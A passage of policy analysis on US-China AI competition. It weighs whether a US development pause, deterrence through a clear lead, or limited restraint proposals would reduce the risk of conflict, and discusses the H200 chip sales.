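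A longer delay would matter more if China did not match it. The best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind, so a single American delay of 60 to 90 days could use up between two-thirds and all of the lead. This might calm Chinese leaders who fear falling behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a closer race can also lead both sides to cut corners, so the delay could either improve or reduce safety.

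### The case for a clear lead

Many American officials think restraint would be a mistake. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. This argument is Jervis's deterrence model applied to AI. If China wants to change the status quo, concessions will encourage it, while a wide American lead might persuade it that competing is hopeless.

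Some evidence suggests that offers to talk can look weak. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining an advantage. The same commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did in November. They were ready to see both weakness and hostility in American behaviour, so a tougher approach might not have impressed them either, and they do not necessarily speak for Xi.

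A lead in AI could help the United States defend its networks, but if Fearon is right, it would make little difference in a nuclear crisis. A lead large enough to make a difference there would give China the strongest reason to build more missiles or consider sabotage.

Patell and Guest propose a form of restraint that would not require the United States to give up its lead in AI. They ask it to forgo only the use of AI to threaten other countries' survival, and they argue that this would serve American interests by making war less likely. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. They accept that their measures would probably not be enough to reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to exploit that advantage.

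An aggressive China could exploit some measures more than others. It would gain almost nothing from an American promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and little from a hotline, but it could keep whatever it gained from American chips or a long American pause in AI development. The closest thing to a real test of rewards is the US decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own. He has an interest in playing down the effect of the sales, but Chinese buyers also have good reason not to depend on a supply that Washington can cut off. The steps that are safest for the United States if China proves hostile are mostly ones that a hostile United States could take as easily as a peaceful one, so they reassure Beijing the least.
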